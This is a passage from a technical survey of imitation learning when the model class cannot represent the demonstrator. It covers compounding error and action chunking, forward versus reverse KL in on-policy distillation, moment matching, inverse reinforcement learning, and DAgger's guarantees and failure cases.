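| −1.25 (the human's in environment 1) | 0 | 2.19 |
| 0.9375 (the human's in environment 2) | 2.19 | 0 |
| 0 (no response to y) | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| −0.156 (best compromise) | 1.09 | 1.09 |

Each human's response removes the deviation in one step in their own environment but more than doubles it in the other. The deviation shrinks in environment 1 only if k is between −2.25 and −0.25, and in environment 2 only if k is between −0.0625 and 1.9375. These ranges don't overlap, so no k shrinks the deviation in both environments.

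Ignoring y fails in environment 1 even though that environment is stable when left alone. A positive y lowers z there, and the lower z pulls y back down. The human's response to z cancels this pull, and a learner that copies the response cancels it too. A policy that never acts would be stable in both environments but would imitate the human poorly.

A learner could copy these linear rules exactly, so the full proof also needs something to make y differ from 0. Half of the runs therefore start in a separate region, where the human's first action is a complicated function of the state. With n demonstrations the learner can estimate this function only to within about εₙ, so y is about that size in the next state. The term 1/(ML²) in the bound is the error a learner makes if it departs from the human's response to z by enough to avoid the instability.

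A learner that knew the environment could consider only policies that stabilize it, although finding a good one might take a lot of computation.

### Unstable environments and random policies

Without open-loop stability, errors can grow exponentially whatever kind of policy is learned. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the human is closed-loop stable, but every offline algorithm has an execution error of at least a constant times min{2^H · εₙ, 1}, even if its policy is random, discontinuous or dependent on the full history. The number of state dimensions has to grow with the logarithm of H, because some strategies can prevent the exponential growth in low dimensions.

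Another theorem also assumes stable environments but allows randomness that varies with the state, as in most mixtures of Gaussian distributions. The guarantee is weaker, in that the error either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with n than the on-expert error does. The error measure gives extra weight to large errors, which are rare in this case.

### What misspecification adds

In all these constructions, the learner can represent the human's policy exactly, so the exponential factor doesn't come from misspecification. It multiplies the estimation error, which more data can reduce, but the amount needed grows quickly with the length of the task. If εₙ is 1/n and the error grows by 5% per step, extending a task from 100 to 200 steps takes about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep the same error.

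If the human's policy is outside the model class, some on-expert error remains no matter how much data the learner has. Suppose the closest policy in the class leaves the robot 0.001 off course at the start, and the deviation then grows by 5% per step. The deviation reaches 1 after about 142 steps, however many demonstrations there are. Misspecification doesn't make this growth inevitable, because a closed-loop stable learner multiplies the remaining error only by a constant, such as the 30 calculated above.

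### Policies that escape the bound

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the escapes with a single number x, which becomes either rx + a or −rx + a after action a. The learner knows r, which is greater than 1, but not the sign. Any smooth deterministic policy lets x grow for one of the two signs. Three less conventional policies don't:

- A policy with memory can work out the sign from what happened after its last action, and then cancel x exactly. Simply alternating between a = −rx and a = rx also works.
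- A random policy can choose between rx and −rx with equal probability. Each step has a 50% chance of setting x to 0 for good, and otherwise multiplies it by 2r. With r = 1.1 and an initial deviation of 0.0001, the expected deviation never exceeds about 0.0003 if we count anything above 1 as 1.
- A non-smooth policy can switch between the two responses as the size of x moves from one narrow band to the next. Within a few steps it picks the right one.

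These policies work on this particular construction, but that doesn't establish that they work in general. They do suggest a reason why two popular methods in robotics succeed. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action, so the randomness of its actions can depend on the state. A policy that uses action chunking predicts several actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between, which gives it a simple form of memory.

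Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on a four-dimensional version of their hard task, with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. They measured how far each policy strayed in the direction in which the human never moves. With plain cloning on a squared-error loss, this deviation grew sharply over the run. During training, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its deviation in actual runs rose. Diffusion policies did better, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions helped further. Adding noise to the training data, using a method from Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues' *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2024), also helped. Over long runs, a policy that took purely random actions strayed less than any learned policy, because the environment is stable when actions don't depend on its state.

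### Why executing several actions at once can help

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for chunking in open-loop stable environments. While a chunk runs, the policy can't react badly to its own deviations, so they fade. Suppose deviations shrink by 10% per step during a chunk, and each new observation of the state can enlarge them up to tenfold. A chunk of 22 actions shrinks a deviation slightly more than tenfold, so deviations no longer grow from one chunk to the next.

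In general, the chunk must be longer than log(K)/log(1/γ), where K is a polynomial in C and L. Then, for any horizon, the sum of squared deviations over the run, with each step's contribution capped at 1, is at most a constant times the squared on-expert error. The same constant would apply to a permanent approximation error, because the bound holds for whatever error the chunked policy makes on the human's states. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action does not guarantee this bound.

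The theorem assumes that each candidate policy would be stable in some simulated environment, which need not resemble the real one. Zhang and colleagues didn't enforce this assumption in their experiments, and chunking still helped. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, regardless of how many actions the model had learned to predict. Very long chunks did worse. The demonstrator was a deterministic network that saw the full state, so hidden context or human inconsistency can't explain the gain. The arm also had a low-level controller that tracked the commanded positions, which tends to make the system open-loop stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

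With human demonstrators, chunking may also help for other reasons. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared it with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. They report the following success rates, using the best chunk length or delay:

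| Tasks | Single actions | Chunks | Delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 manipulation tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Can (picking and placing) | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

Part of the gain comes from a larger policy class. When people open a drawer, for example, they often pause after gripping the handle. A policy that sees only the current state can't tell how long the pause has lasted, so the human's behavior lies outside its class. Chunked and delayed policies can represent the pause. But across the Libero-90 tasks, there was little correlation between how much a delay improved the prediction of human actions and how much chunking improved success.

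Lazzati and colleagues also prove that chunks and delays are equally good at limiting compounding in environments where deviations don't grow by themselves but may not fade. For a chunk or delay of k steps, the factor falls from order 2^H to order (k+1)^(H/k). With H = 100 and k = 10, it falls from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁰, which is still enormous. The constant factor that Zhang and colleagues obtain depends on deviations fading.

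It is doubtful that deviations fade in practice. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) slightly changed a single action at each of many states in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, then replayed the later actions unchanged. Over the next 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank, by at least half, for at most 5.5% of the states in any task. It clearly grew, at least doubling, for 3% to 31% of them, depending on the task. For most states, the change in deviation was too small or too uncertain to classify.

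Deviations tended to rise quickly and then level off, so over only 8 steps, the deviation clearly grew from 40% to 85% of the states. Leveling off is better than unlimited exponential growth, but the theorem assumes that deviations shrink steadily. Choosing a new action at every step rarely made them shrink either.

### Demonstrations that include small deviations

The learner in the two-environment example failed because no demonstration showed the human correcting a nonzero y. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang et al., 2022) gives a condition that rules out this failure. Suppose the human is closed-loop stable, and the learner's action is within (1−γ)ε/C of the human's in every state within ε of the human's path. Then the learner never strays further than ε from that path. While it stays this close, its action errors are small enough that stability keeps their combined effect below ε. For C = 1 and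 γ = 0.9, the actions have to match to within ε/10.

Ordinary demonstrations show the human's actions only in the states the human visited. Two later results therefore needed more than demonstrations. The 2022 method also used information about how the human's action changes with the state, and the 2024 guarantee by Block and colleagues relied on augmented data and a separate stabilization procedure.

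Plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the human's own states are sufficiently spread out. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for smooth deterministic policies and a closed-loop stable human, even when the environment is open-loop unstable. At each step after the first, the states must have a probability density that changes gradually over a convex region containing nearly all of them. The execution error is then at most of order H times the on-expert error, plus a small term for states near the edge of the region.

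Zhang and colleagues create this variety by adding random noise to the human's actions as the robot executes them. The data set records the action the human intended, so it shows how the human corrects the resulting deviations. The noise pushes the robot in the same directions as the learner's own action errors would, and the directions in which deviations grow fastest get the most data. With half of the demonstrations noisy and half clean, the squared error of the run is at most of order H/σ² times the squared on-expert error on this mixture, where σ is the size of the noise. This guarantee requires a closed-loop stable human and a smooth environment and learner, but not open-loop stability. The lower bound for unstable environments doesn't apply because the demonstrations are no longer ordinary human runs.

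Half of the demonstrations are recorded without noise because noisy ones alone can miss the human's path. In high dimensions, random noise is almost never close to zero, so the noisy runs pass around the path and the learner has to extrapolate what the human does on it. Adding more noisy demonstrations doesn't remove the resulting error unless their number is exponentially large.

In 300-step tests on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, one round of noisy data collection worked about as well as methods that repeatedly gather corrections based on the learner's mistakes. On HalfCheetah, larger noise helped, up to about 0.4 in each action coordinate on a scale from −1 to 1. At that noise level, recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones failed badly. The experts in these tests were trained networks, which can tolerate a random push at every step. Zhang and colleagues caution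 that such noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

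## Should the learner minimize forward KL, reverse KL or a gap in moments?

With unlimited data, cloning returns whichever policy in the class has the smallest forward KL from the human. A learner could instead minimize the reverse KL, which averages over the learner's own behavior, or a gap in moments. A moment is the average of some chosen quantity over a run, such as the number of collisions.

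Minimizing each of the three objectives can lead to very different policies when the model class doesn't contain the human's policy. If the class does contain it, that policy makes all three objectives zero, though other policies may also make the moment gap zero if they match the human on the chosen quantities.

### One obstacle and two ways around it

Suppose a human steers around an obstacle at position 0. Half the time they pass near −2 and half the time near +2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each side. The learner can only output a single Gaussian over positions. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example with a racing car.

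The Gaussian with the smallest forward KL has the same mean and variance as the human's positions. It is therefore centered on the obstacle, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.06. The Gaussian with the smallest reverse KL covers only one side, with a mean near 2 or −2 and a standard deviation near 0.5.

| | Human | Forward-KL fit | Reverse-KL fit (right side) |
|---|---|---|---|
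| Passes within 1 of the obstacle | 2.3% | 37% | 2.3% |
| Passes on the left | 50% | 50% | almost never |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.72 | 15.3 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 2.10 | 0.69 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Forward KL is large when the model gives little probability to something the human often does, so minimizing it spreads the model over all the peaks, or modes, of the human's distribution, including the gap between them (mode-covering behavior). Reverse KL is large when the model often does something the human rarely does. Minimizing it tends to concentrate the model on one peak (mode-seeking behavior), because dropping a peak adds little to reverse KL. If the human has k equally common and well-separated options, a model that reproduces only one has a reverse KL of log k, which is 0.69 for two options and 2.3 for ten.

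The two fits are almost equally far from the human in total variation, so their worst-case losses over all returns are almost equal, but they do badly on different returns. If the return is 1 for staying at least 1 away from the obstacle and 0 otherwise, the forward-KL fit loses 0.35 and the reverse-KL fit loses nothing. If the return is 1 for passing on the left, the forward-KL fit loses nothing and the reverse-KL fit that passes on the right loses 0.5.

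Ke and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with three actions, in which the human chooses a and b equally often and never c. The learner could always choose a, always choose b, or mix all three. Minimizing forward KL selected the mixture, while minimizing reverse KL selected a single action. Minimizing forward KL would select the mixture even if it chose c 80% of the time, because a policy that never chooses one of the human's actions has infinite forward KL.

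### Why reverse KL is hard to measure against a human

The learner can minimize forward KL using demonstrations alone, because it differs from the log-loss only by a constant. The reverse KL over whole trajectories is

KL(P^π ‖ P⋆) = Σₕ E[log π(aₕ|sₕ) − log π⋆(aₕ|sₕ)]

where the average is over the learner's own runs. Computing it takes practice runs and the human's probability for each of the learner's actions, which people can't supply.

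It is possible to estimate reverse KL from samples instead. Ke and colleagues treat it as one member of a family called f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(P, Q) = Σ Q(x) · f(P(x)/Q(x))

for a convex function f. If P is the human's distribution and Q the learner's, f(u) = u log u gives forward KL, f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL, and f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation. Every f-divergence is also the solution to a maximization problem:

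D_f(P, Q) = max over φ of [average of φ over P − average of f\*(φ) over Q]

Here f\*(t) is the largest value of tu − f(u) over all u. Both averages can be estimated from samples alone, so an algorithm can train one network, the discriminator, to find φ, and use reinforcement learning to train the policy to reduce the resulting estimate. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) describes the same method. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, the method becomes generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), except that GAIL also has an entropy term.

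For reverse KL, the best φ is −Q(x)/P(x), which has no lower limit when the human rarely or never does x. Ke and colleagues warn that estimating it may take exponentially many samples. Suppose a learner takes some action 1% of the time. That action adds 0.046 to the reverse KL if the human takes it once in 10,000 times, 0.16 if the human takes it once in a billion times, and infinity if the human never takes it. In all three cases, a set of 1,000 human choices will probably not include the action.

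The discriminator also makes training unstable. When Ke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, they had to mix in 20% of the true reward to make training converge reliably. Reverse KL then reached a higher reward than GAIL in three of six tasks and a similar reward in the other three. The demonstrators were trained policies with a single mode, so these tests don't show how well the method handles varied human behavior.

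### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains a small network, the student, on text that it writes itself, using the action probabilities of a larger network, the teacher.

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) minimize the reverse KL over whole responses. They argue that a small student trained with forward KL gives too much probability to text that the teacher would almost never write. They train the student with reinforcement learning, and the reward for each token is log p − log q, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's.

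This led the students to produce degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher gave high probability. The objective also favored short responses, and some students learned to produce empty ones. Gu and colleagues addressed the repetition by giving the teacher's probabilities a 20% weight when sampling each token, and the short responses by averaging the reward over the remaining tokens instead of summing it.

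*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) introduced a more general method with two independent settings. One is the fraction of training text that the student writes, from 0 to 1. The other is the divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions, which can be forward KL, reverse KL or something in between. On-policy training therefore doesn't have to use reverse KL. Each update holds the student's text fixed and changes only the student's predictions for each token. This is more stable than reinforcement learning, but it ignores how a token affects the states the student reaches later.

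Using either method to imitate people requires a stand-in network trained on human data, which may also be misspecified. In the steering example, suppose the stand-in is the single Gaussian with the smallest forward KL. A student limited to single Gaussians can copy it exactly, which gives a reverse KL of zero, yet the student passes within 1 of the obstacle 37% of the time. If the stand-in has two peaks, like the human policy, the student steers to one side. Minimizing reverse KL therefore removes only the errors that come from the student's own limits, not those it inherits from the stand-in.

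### Does reverse KL reduce diversity?

Recent experiments, all with neural networks as teachers, mostly confirm that reverse KL improves individual answers and reduces variety, but they differ on how much and why.

Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, found that reverse KL produced responses with a higher word-overlap score than forward KL, but a smaller share of distinct two-word sequences (0.600 compared with 0.755). Students trained with reverse KL also had higher average confidence in their predictions (0.91 compared with 0.75), exceeding the teacher's. Diversity hardly differed on a measure that compares whole responses with each other. Gu and colleagues had also reported a negligible loss of diversity.

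Luong and colleagues explain the overconfidence by splitting the reverse KL at a single token into two parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(target or not) + (1 − q_m) · KL(among the other tokens)

where q_m is the probability that the student gives to the target token. If the student can't match the teacher on the other tokens, it can still shrink the second term by raising q_m. The objective therefore pushes q_m up even when it already equals the teacher's probability. Replacing 1 − q_m with a constant removes this pressure, and in their experiments this change improved both the quality and the diversity of the responses. Some of the lost variety therefore comes from this particular formula, and isn't a price that every accurate small model has to pay.

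*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied the divergence and the source of the text separately, using math problems and a student with 0.6 billion parameters. Reverse KL lowered the entropy of the student's predictions, and forward KL raised it. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. Each result comes from a single training run, though the pattern held for every teacher, across several sizes. This suggests that on-policy distillation narrows a model's output because it usually uses reverse KL, not because the student trains on its own text.

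The gain in accuracy from reverse KL can be modest. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites matched comparisons on math problems in which reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher than forward KL on average. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, reverse KL also led to low entropy and much longer responses. The survey also reports that reverse KL can raise entropy in some conditions, so mode-seeking is a tendency that need not hold at every training step.

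*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which reverse KL made a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in several attempts. It also describes a remedy that uses reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain.

Forward KL can also cause problems in on-policy training. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that training collapsed when a student with 1.5 billion parameters used forward KL, while reverse KL was the most stable of three objectives and scored best on competition mathematics. But Agarwal and colleagues successfully used forward KL to train students on text the students had generated, for both summarization and arithmetic, and concluded that the best divergence depends on the task.

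The training setup can also narrow a model's behavior. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) tested a model that acts as its own teacher after being shown one of its correct answers. In a task with 100 actions and two equally good groups of them, the model collapsed onto the group it had slightly favored at the start. A KL penalty for departing from the original model didn't prevent this. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also attributes the loss of diversity to training on text from one or two closely related teachers, and recommends using several differently trained models.

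### Matching moments as a game

Unlike either KL divergence, moment matching distinguishes differences from the human that affect the return from differences that don't. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe it as a game between a learner and a discriminator. The discriminator chooses a function on which the learner and the human differ as much as possible, and the learner chooses a policy that makes this difference small. If the discriminator can choose the function that determines the true return, the largest difference is an upper bound on the lost return.

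Two of the game's three versions use a value function Q^π(s,a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following policy π.

- Reward moments compare total rewards. The discriminator picks a reward function f and compares the average of Σ f(s,a) over the learner's runs with its average over the human's runs.
- Off-policy-value moments compare actions in the states that the human reaches. The discriminator picks f from the possible value functions of the learner, and compares f at the learner's action with f at the human's.
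- On-policy-value moments compare actions in the states that the learner reaches. Here f is a possible value function of the human, so it measures what an action would cost if the human took over afterwards.

In the table below, ε is the largest per-step difference that the discriminator can still detect, as a fraction of the maximum possible difference. Recoverability, μ, is the most that one wrong action can reduce total reward if the human takes over afterwards.

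| Moments | Practice runs | Queries to the human | Lost return is at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | yes | no | εH |
| Off-policy value | no | no | εH² |
| On-policy value | yes | yes | εμH |

Cloning belongs in the off-policy-value row. The on-policy-value row includes DAgger, an algorithm in which the human repeatedly says what they would do in states the learner has reached. Unlike minimizing reverse KL, DAgger requires only the human's actions, not their probabilities.

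Swamy and colleagues use a cliff to show why the first two bounds differ. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the human never steps off the cliff, and anyone who falls stays at the bottom. A learner that steps off at the first step in 10% of its runs makes 0.1 wrong actions over the 100 states of a human run, so its off-policy error is about 0.001 per step. But it spends an average of about 10 steps per run at the bottom. With reward moments, the discriminator can penalize every step at the bottom, so a learner with an error of 0.001 can fall in only about 0.1% of runs and spends an average of about 0.1 steps per run there.

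Long tasks can still be hard despite the linear bound. Reward moments already include the consequences of each mistake, so keeping ε small can require fewer wrong actions as the task gets longer. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the human can't recover from a mistake, even a fixed error rate in a single state can reduce total reward by an amount proportional to H². They conclude that neither on-policy method solves this problem for such tasks.

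### What the game does when no policy matches

Swamy and colleagues assume the policy class contains the human's policy, so the best achievable gap is zero. Their bounds still apply if a restricted class keeps ε above zero. With unlimited data and practice, a learner that solves the reward game returns the policy with the smallest worst-case gap in its class. If every policy in the class falls off the cliff in at least 10% of runs, ε can't be much below 0.1, and the learner loses about 10 steps out of 100.

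They also assume that the class is convex, which a learner can achieve by choosing at random between several policies at the start of each run. In the steering example, this would remove the misspecification, because a learner that flips a coin between a Gaussian at −2 and a Gaussian at 2 reproduces the human's distribution exactly.

Without such mixing, the choice of moments determines the compromise. If the discriminator can use any return between 0 and 1, the largest gap is the total variation, which barely distinguishes the two fits. If it can use only the average position and its average square, the forward-KL fit matches the human exactly on both but still passes close to the obstacle 37% of the time. The discriminator could instead use how often the learner passes within 1 of the obstacle and how often it passes on the left. Neither moment measures whether the learner stays on the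 road, so a Gaussian centered at 0 with a standard deviation of about 35 matches the human on both even though it ends up more than 10 away from the obstacle 78% of the time.

Swamy and colleagues show that better moments help a simulated drone fly through a forest. The demonstrator swerved around trees sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. DAgger, trained to match the average action, hit the first tree, while a version with moments for swerving in either direction got through.

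Reward matching can also require a large search. With two actions at each of 20 steps, and a different state after every sequence of actions, the learner may have to search over 1,048,576 trajectories. Value matching involves only 40 choices, two at each step. Starting practice runs from states the human reached can reduce the search for reward matching. The learner must also be able to evaluate the moments. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) notes that the learner can't do this directly if the moments depend on context that only the human observed.

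### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the human's behavior, then looks for a policy that does well on it. This is the reward game with the discriminator's function as the inferred reward. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) show that it can need fewer demonstrations than cloning, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards rather than the number of candidate policies. But the learner also needs practice runs to learn how the environment responds, and the guarantee assumes that the candidate rewards include the true one.

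Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a version that also covers misspecification. It solves

min over rewards r, max over policies π of [J_r(π) − J_r(human) + β · entropy(π)]

where J_r is the average total reward under r, estimated from the demonstrations for the human. The entropy term rewards variety. For any given r, the best policy makes an action exponentially more likely as its value rises, and is called soft-optimal.

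With unlimited data, a reward's loss in this game is exactly β times the log-loss of the soft-optimal policy for that reward. The entropy term therefore turns moment matching into forward KL minimization, which is also cloning's objective, but over a class of policies defined by rewards.

The human's policy lies outside the model class here if no candidate reward makes it soft-optimal. For rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the learner's joint KL from the human by the smallest joint KL in the class plus a term of order 1/n, so the approximation ratio is 1. Xu and colleagues showed that in some problems a ratio of exactly 1 forces an extra error that shrinks only like 1/√n. The 1/n rate is possible here because the loss is convex and, by assumption, curves upward in every direction of the feature weights.

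Because joint KL can be too large to limit the lost return on a long task, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a second bound that doesn't use KL. If the true reward is among the candidates, the lost return is at most

β · (largest difference in entropy between policies) + 2 · (largest error in estimating the human's return)

where the estimation error is the largest over all candidate rewards and shrinks like 1/√n. Restricting the learner to a policy class adds the smallest worst-case reward gap in that class. This gap can be small even if every policy in the class is easy to tell apart from the human.

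The second bound also avoids the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for continuous actions, because it assumes that the learner knows how the environment responds. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the learner knows this only approximately.

### Matching behavior or matching performance

Forward KL is the natural choice for reproducing the human's distribution. A simulator of drivers or survey respondents has to match how often people make each choice, and cloning can learn those proportions from demonstrations alone. However, minimizing forward KL doesn't always select the policy closest to the human in total variation.

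Matching reward moments suits a learner that only has to perform as well as the human. The learner can drop variety that doesn't affect the return and use its limited capacity where mistakes would lower the return most. This matching requires practice runs and a set of candidate rewards that includes everything that matters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend inverse reinforcement learning when a simple reward explains behavior that would be hard to describe as a policy, and cloning when the policy is simple but none of the candidate rewards explains it.

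Reverse KL guarantees neither goal. It suits a small model that should write one plausible answer, if a better model can supply the probabilities. It also heavily penalizes behavior that the human never shows, which makes it relevant to rare, harmful acts, but this protection is only as reliable as the estimate of the human's probabilities.

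## What is gained by querying the human on the learner's own states?

Demonstrations rarely show how a person steers a car back from the curb, because the person rarely drifts toward it. In interactive imitation, the learner acts first, and the human then says what they would have done in the states it reached, including those its own mistakes led to. How much this helps when the human's policy is outside the model class depends on how closely a policy in the class can match the human's answers.

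### How DAgger works

The best-known interactive algorithm is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It works as follows:

1. The human performs the task, and the learner clones the demonstrations.
2. The learner's current policy performs the task. The human labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken, but the label doesn't affect the run.
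3. The learner adds the labeled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for N rounds, and the algorithm returns the policy that does best in validation.

The human can take control at a random fraction of the steps in early rounds. Otherwise, the human would label many states that the first, poorly trained policies visit but a better policy never reaches.

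Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game in which a cloned linear model kept leaving the track, no matter how much data it had. The model received only a 25-by-19-pixel image, so the model class almost certainly didn't contain the human driver's policy. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never did after 15.

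In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, which the learner could not. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck right in front of one. DAgger collected the program's labels for those positions and learned to get unstuck. Its best policy still covered only about 3,030 units of stages roughly 4,250 units long, so querying the demonstrator did not remove every failure.

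### Recoverability and the linear bound

The bound for DAgger depends on recoverability, μ. To define it exactly, let Q⋆(s,a) be the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and letting the human finish. Then μ is the smallest number for which

Q⋆(s, π⋆(s)) − Q⋆(s, a) ≤ μ

for every action a in every state s the learner can reach. If each step earns between 0 and 1, drifting out of lane on an empty road might cost 2 or 3, while driving off a cliff could cost nearly H.

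Suppose the human is deterministic, and let ε be the learner's average probability of disagreeing with the human *in the states the learner itself reaches*. Ross and colleagues bound the lost return by handing over control one step at a time:

1. Consider runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the human finishes. With t = 0 this is a human run, and with t = H it is a learner run.
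2. Compare the runs for t − 1 and t. The learner controls every step before step t in both, so both have the same distribution of states at step t. They differ only in who acts there.
3. If the two would choose the same action, nothing changes. If not, the change costs at most μ, because the human acts from then on.
4. The expected loss from handing over step t is therefore at most μ times the probability of disagreement at that step.

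Adding up the H steps gives

J(π⋆) − J(π) ≤ μHε

With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and μ = 5, the learner loses at most 5 points. If mistakes are permanent, μ can be as large as 100, and the bound is then no better than the quadratic bound for behavior cloning.

A small μ doesn't guarantee that queries help. Foster and colleagues prove that their lower bound for a human inside the model class still holds when μ = 1, even if we count only the runs in which the learner queries the human. The case for interaction is stronger when the human is outside the class.

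### What ε means under misspecification

DAgger's guarantee is

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ μH · (ε_N + regret/N)

Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy in the class, averaged over the states that the learned policies visited in all N rounds. The regret is the number of extra mistakes the learned policies made compared with that single policy. If the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, the regret term contributes only a constant after about μH rounds. More rounds don't remove ε_N, which is zero if the class contains the human's policy and usually positive otherwise.

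A small example shows how different ε_N can be from the error on the human's states. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each step on course and 0 off course. A correct action puts or keeps it on course, and a wrong one puts or keeps it off. The human never errs and could correct any mistake in one step, so μ = 1. The model class contains only two policies:

| | Error rate on course | Error rate off course | Share of a long run spent off course |
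|---|---|---|---|
| Precise policy | 0.1% | 99% | 9.1% |
| Steady policy | 1% | 10% | 1.1% |

The demonstrations contain only on-course states, so cloning returns the precise policy, which stays off course for about 100 steps after each slip. DAgger's next round collects labels for those steps. The steady policy makes fewer mistakes than the precise one on the combined data, so DAgger returns it. Over 10,000 steps, the cloned policy loses about 900 points and DAgger's policy loses about 110.

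The lowest error in this class is 0.1% on the human's states but 1.1% on the states that DAgger's final policy visits. If the class contained only the precise policy, ε_N would approach 9.1%, which is 91 times that policy's error on the human's states. The small μ doesn't prevent this, because μ measures the human's ability to recover from a mistake, not the learner's.

Queries also don't supply missing inputs. If a driver brakes because of a horn but the model receives no audio, identical images will have different labels whether they come from the human's runs or the learner's.

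### When DAgger picks the worse policy

DAgger's objective can also favor the wrong policy. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives an example in which an expert skier takes a fast, difficult route. The learner can choose between two policies. One takes an easy route and incurs a total penalty of 1. The other starts down the fast route as the expert does, but can't follow it and crashes, which brings a total penalty of H − 1 over H steps, or 99 over 100 steps.

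The two policies differ only in their choice at the top, where the second agrees with the expert, so any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero ends up choosing the second policy almost every time. Weighting each mistake by the harm it causes doesn't help if that calculation assumes the expert takes over afterward, because starting down the fast route is harmless for someone who can ski the rest of it.

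Li and Zhang point out another weakness of the guarantee. The value of ε_N depends on which states the learners visit, so it is hard to control in advance without further assumptions.

Li and Zhang's algorithm addresses the narrower problem of keeping the regret small for general policy classes with discrete actions. Earlier efficient algorithms needed a convex loss or a special kind of policy class. In each round, the algorithm trains an ensemble of policies, each on the data so far plus a different random set of artificial examples. The number of labels needed to make the regret term small grows like μ²H², compared with H⁴ in the corresponding analysis of cloning. For H = 100 and μ = 5, these differ by a factor of 400. The method needs a source of states that covers everywhere any policy in the class might go.

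A simpler version, Bootstrap-DAgger, drops this requirement and trains each ensemble member on a random resample of the data. Li and Zhang tested it on four simulated walking and running tasks, with 50 labels per round. Some learners had smaller networks than the expert. Bootstrap-DAgger with five members beat both DAgger and cloning in nearly every case, and the gaps were clearest when the learner's network was too small. The gain came from collecting better data. A single network trained on the ensemble's data did about as well as the ensemble, while an ensemble trained on DAgger's data did no better than DAgger.

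### A case where even a perfect adviser doesn't help

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, prove that no algorithm can solve the misspecified problem efficiently in general, even when the learner gets more informative feedback than in DAgger. For any state and action, the learner can query Q⋆(s,a), the expected reward if the expert takes over after that action. If the class contains the expert's policy, AggreVaTe needs only about A²H² log(|Π|/δ)/ε² practice runs and as many queries, where A is the number of actions and ε here is the allowed loss.

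If the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, the number can grow exponentially with H. The proof uses a task that works roughly like this:

- The learner enters a code, one bit per step, for H − 1 steps. One secret code earns a reward of 1.
- Almost every other code leads to a random yes-or-no question from a list of about 2^H. A correct answer also earns 1.
- The expert knows all the answers. The model class contains one policy for each possible code and none that knows the answers.

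The best policy in the class enters the secret code and earns as much as the expert. But for most of the task, the adviser's answers contain no information about the code, because the expert can earn the reward after any choice. The learner must either test the codes one by one near the end or learn the answers to about 2^H questions. With H = 30 steps, there are up to 537 million codes.

This also rules out the more modest goal of matching the best policy in the class, because that policy is as good as the expert here. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use the result to show that efficient imitation under misspecification needs some structural assumption. The task is artificial, but the problem is realistic, because experts give advice that relies on their own abilities and may not lead to a solution that suits a weaker learner.

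### Experiments with teachers the student can and can't copy

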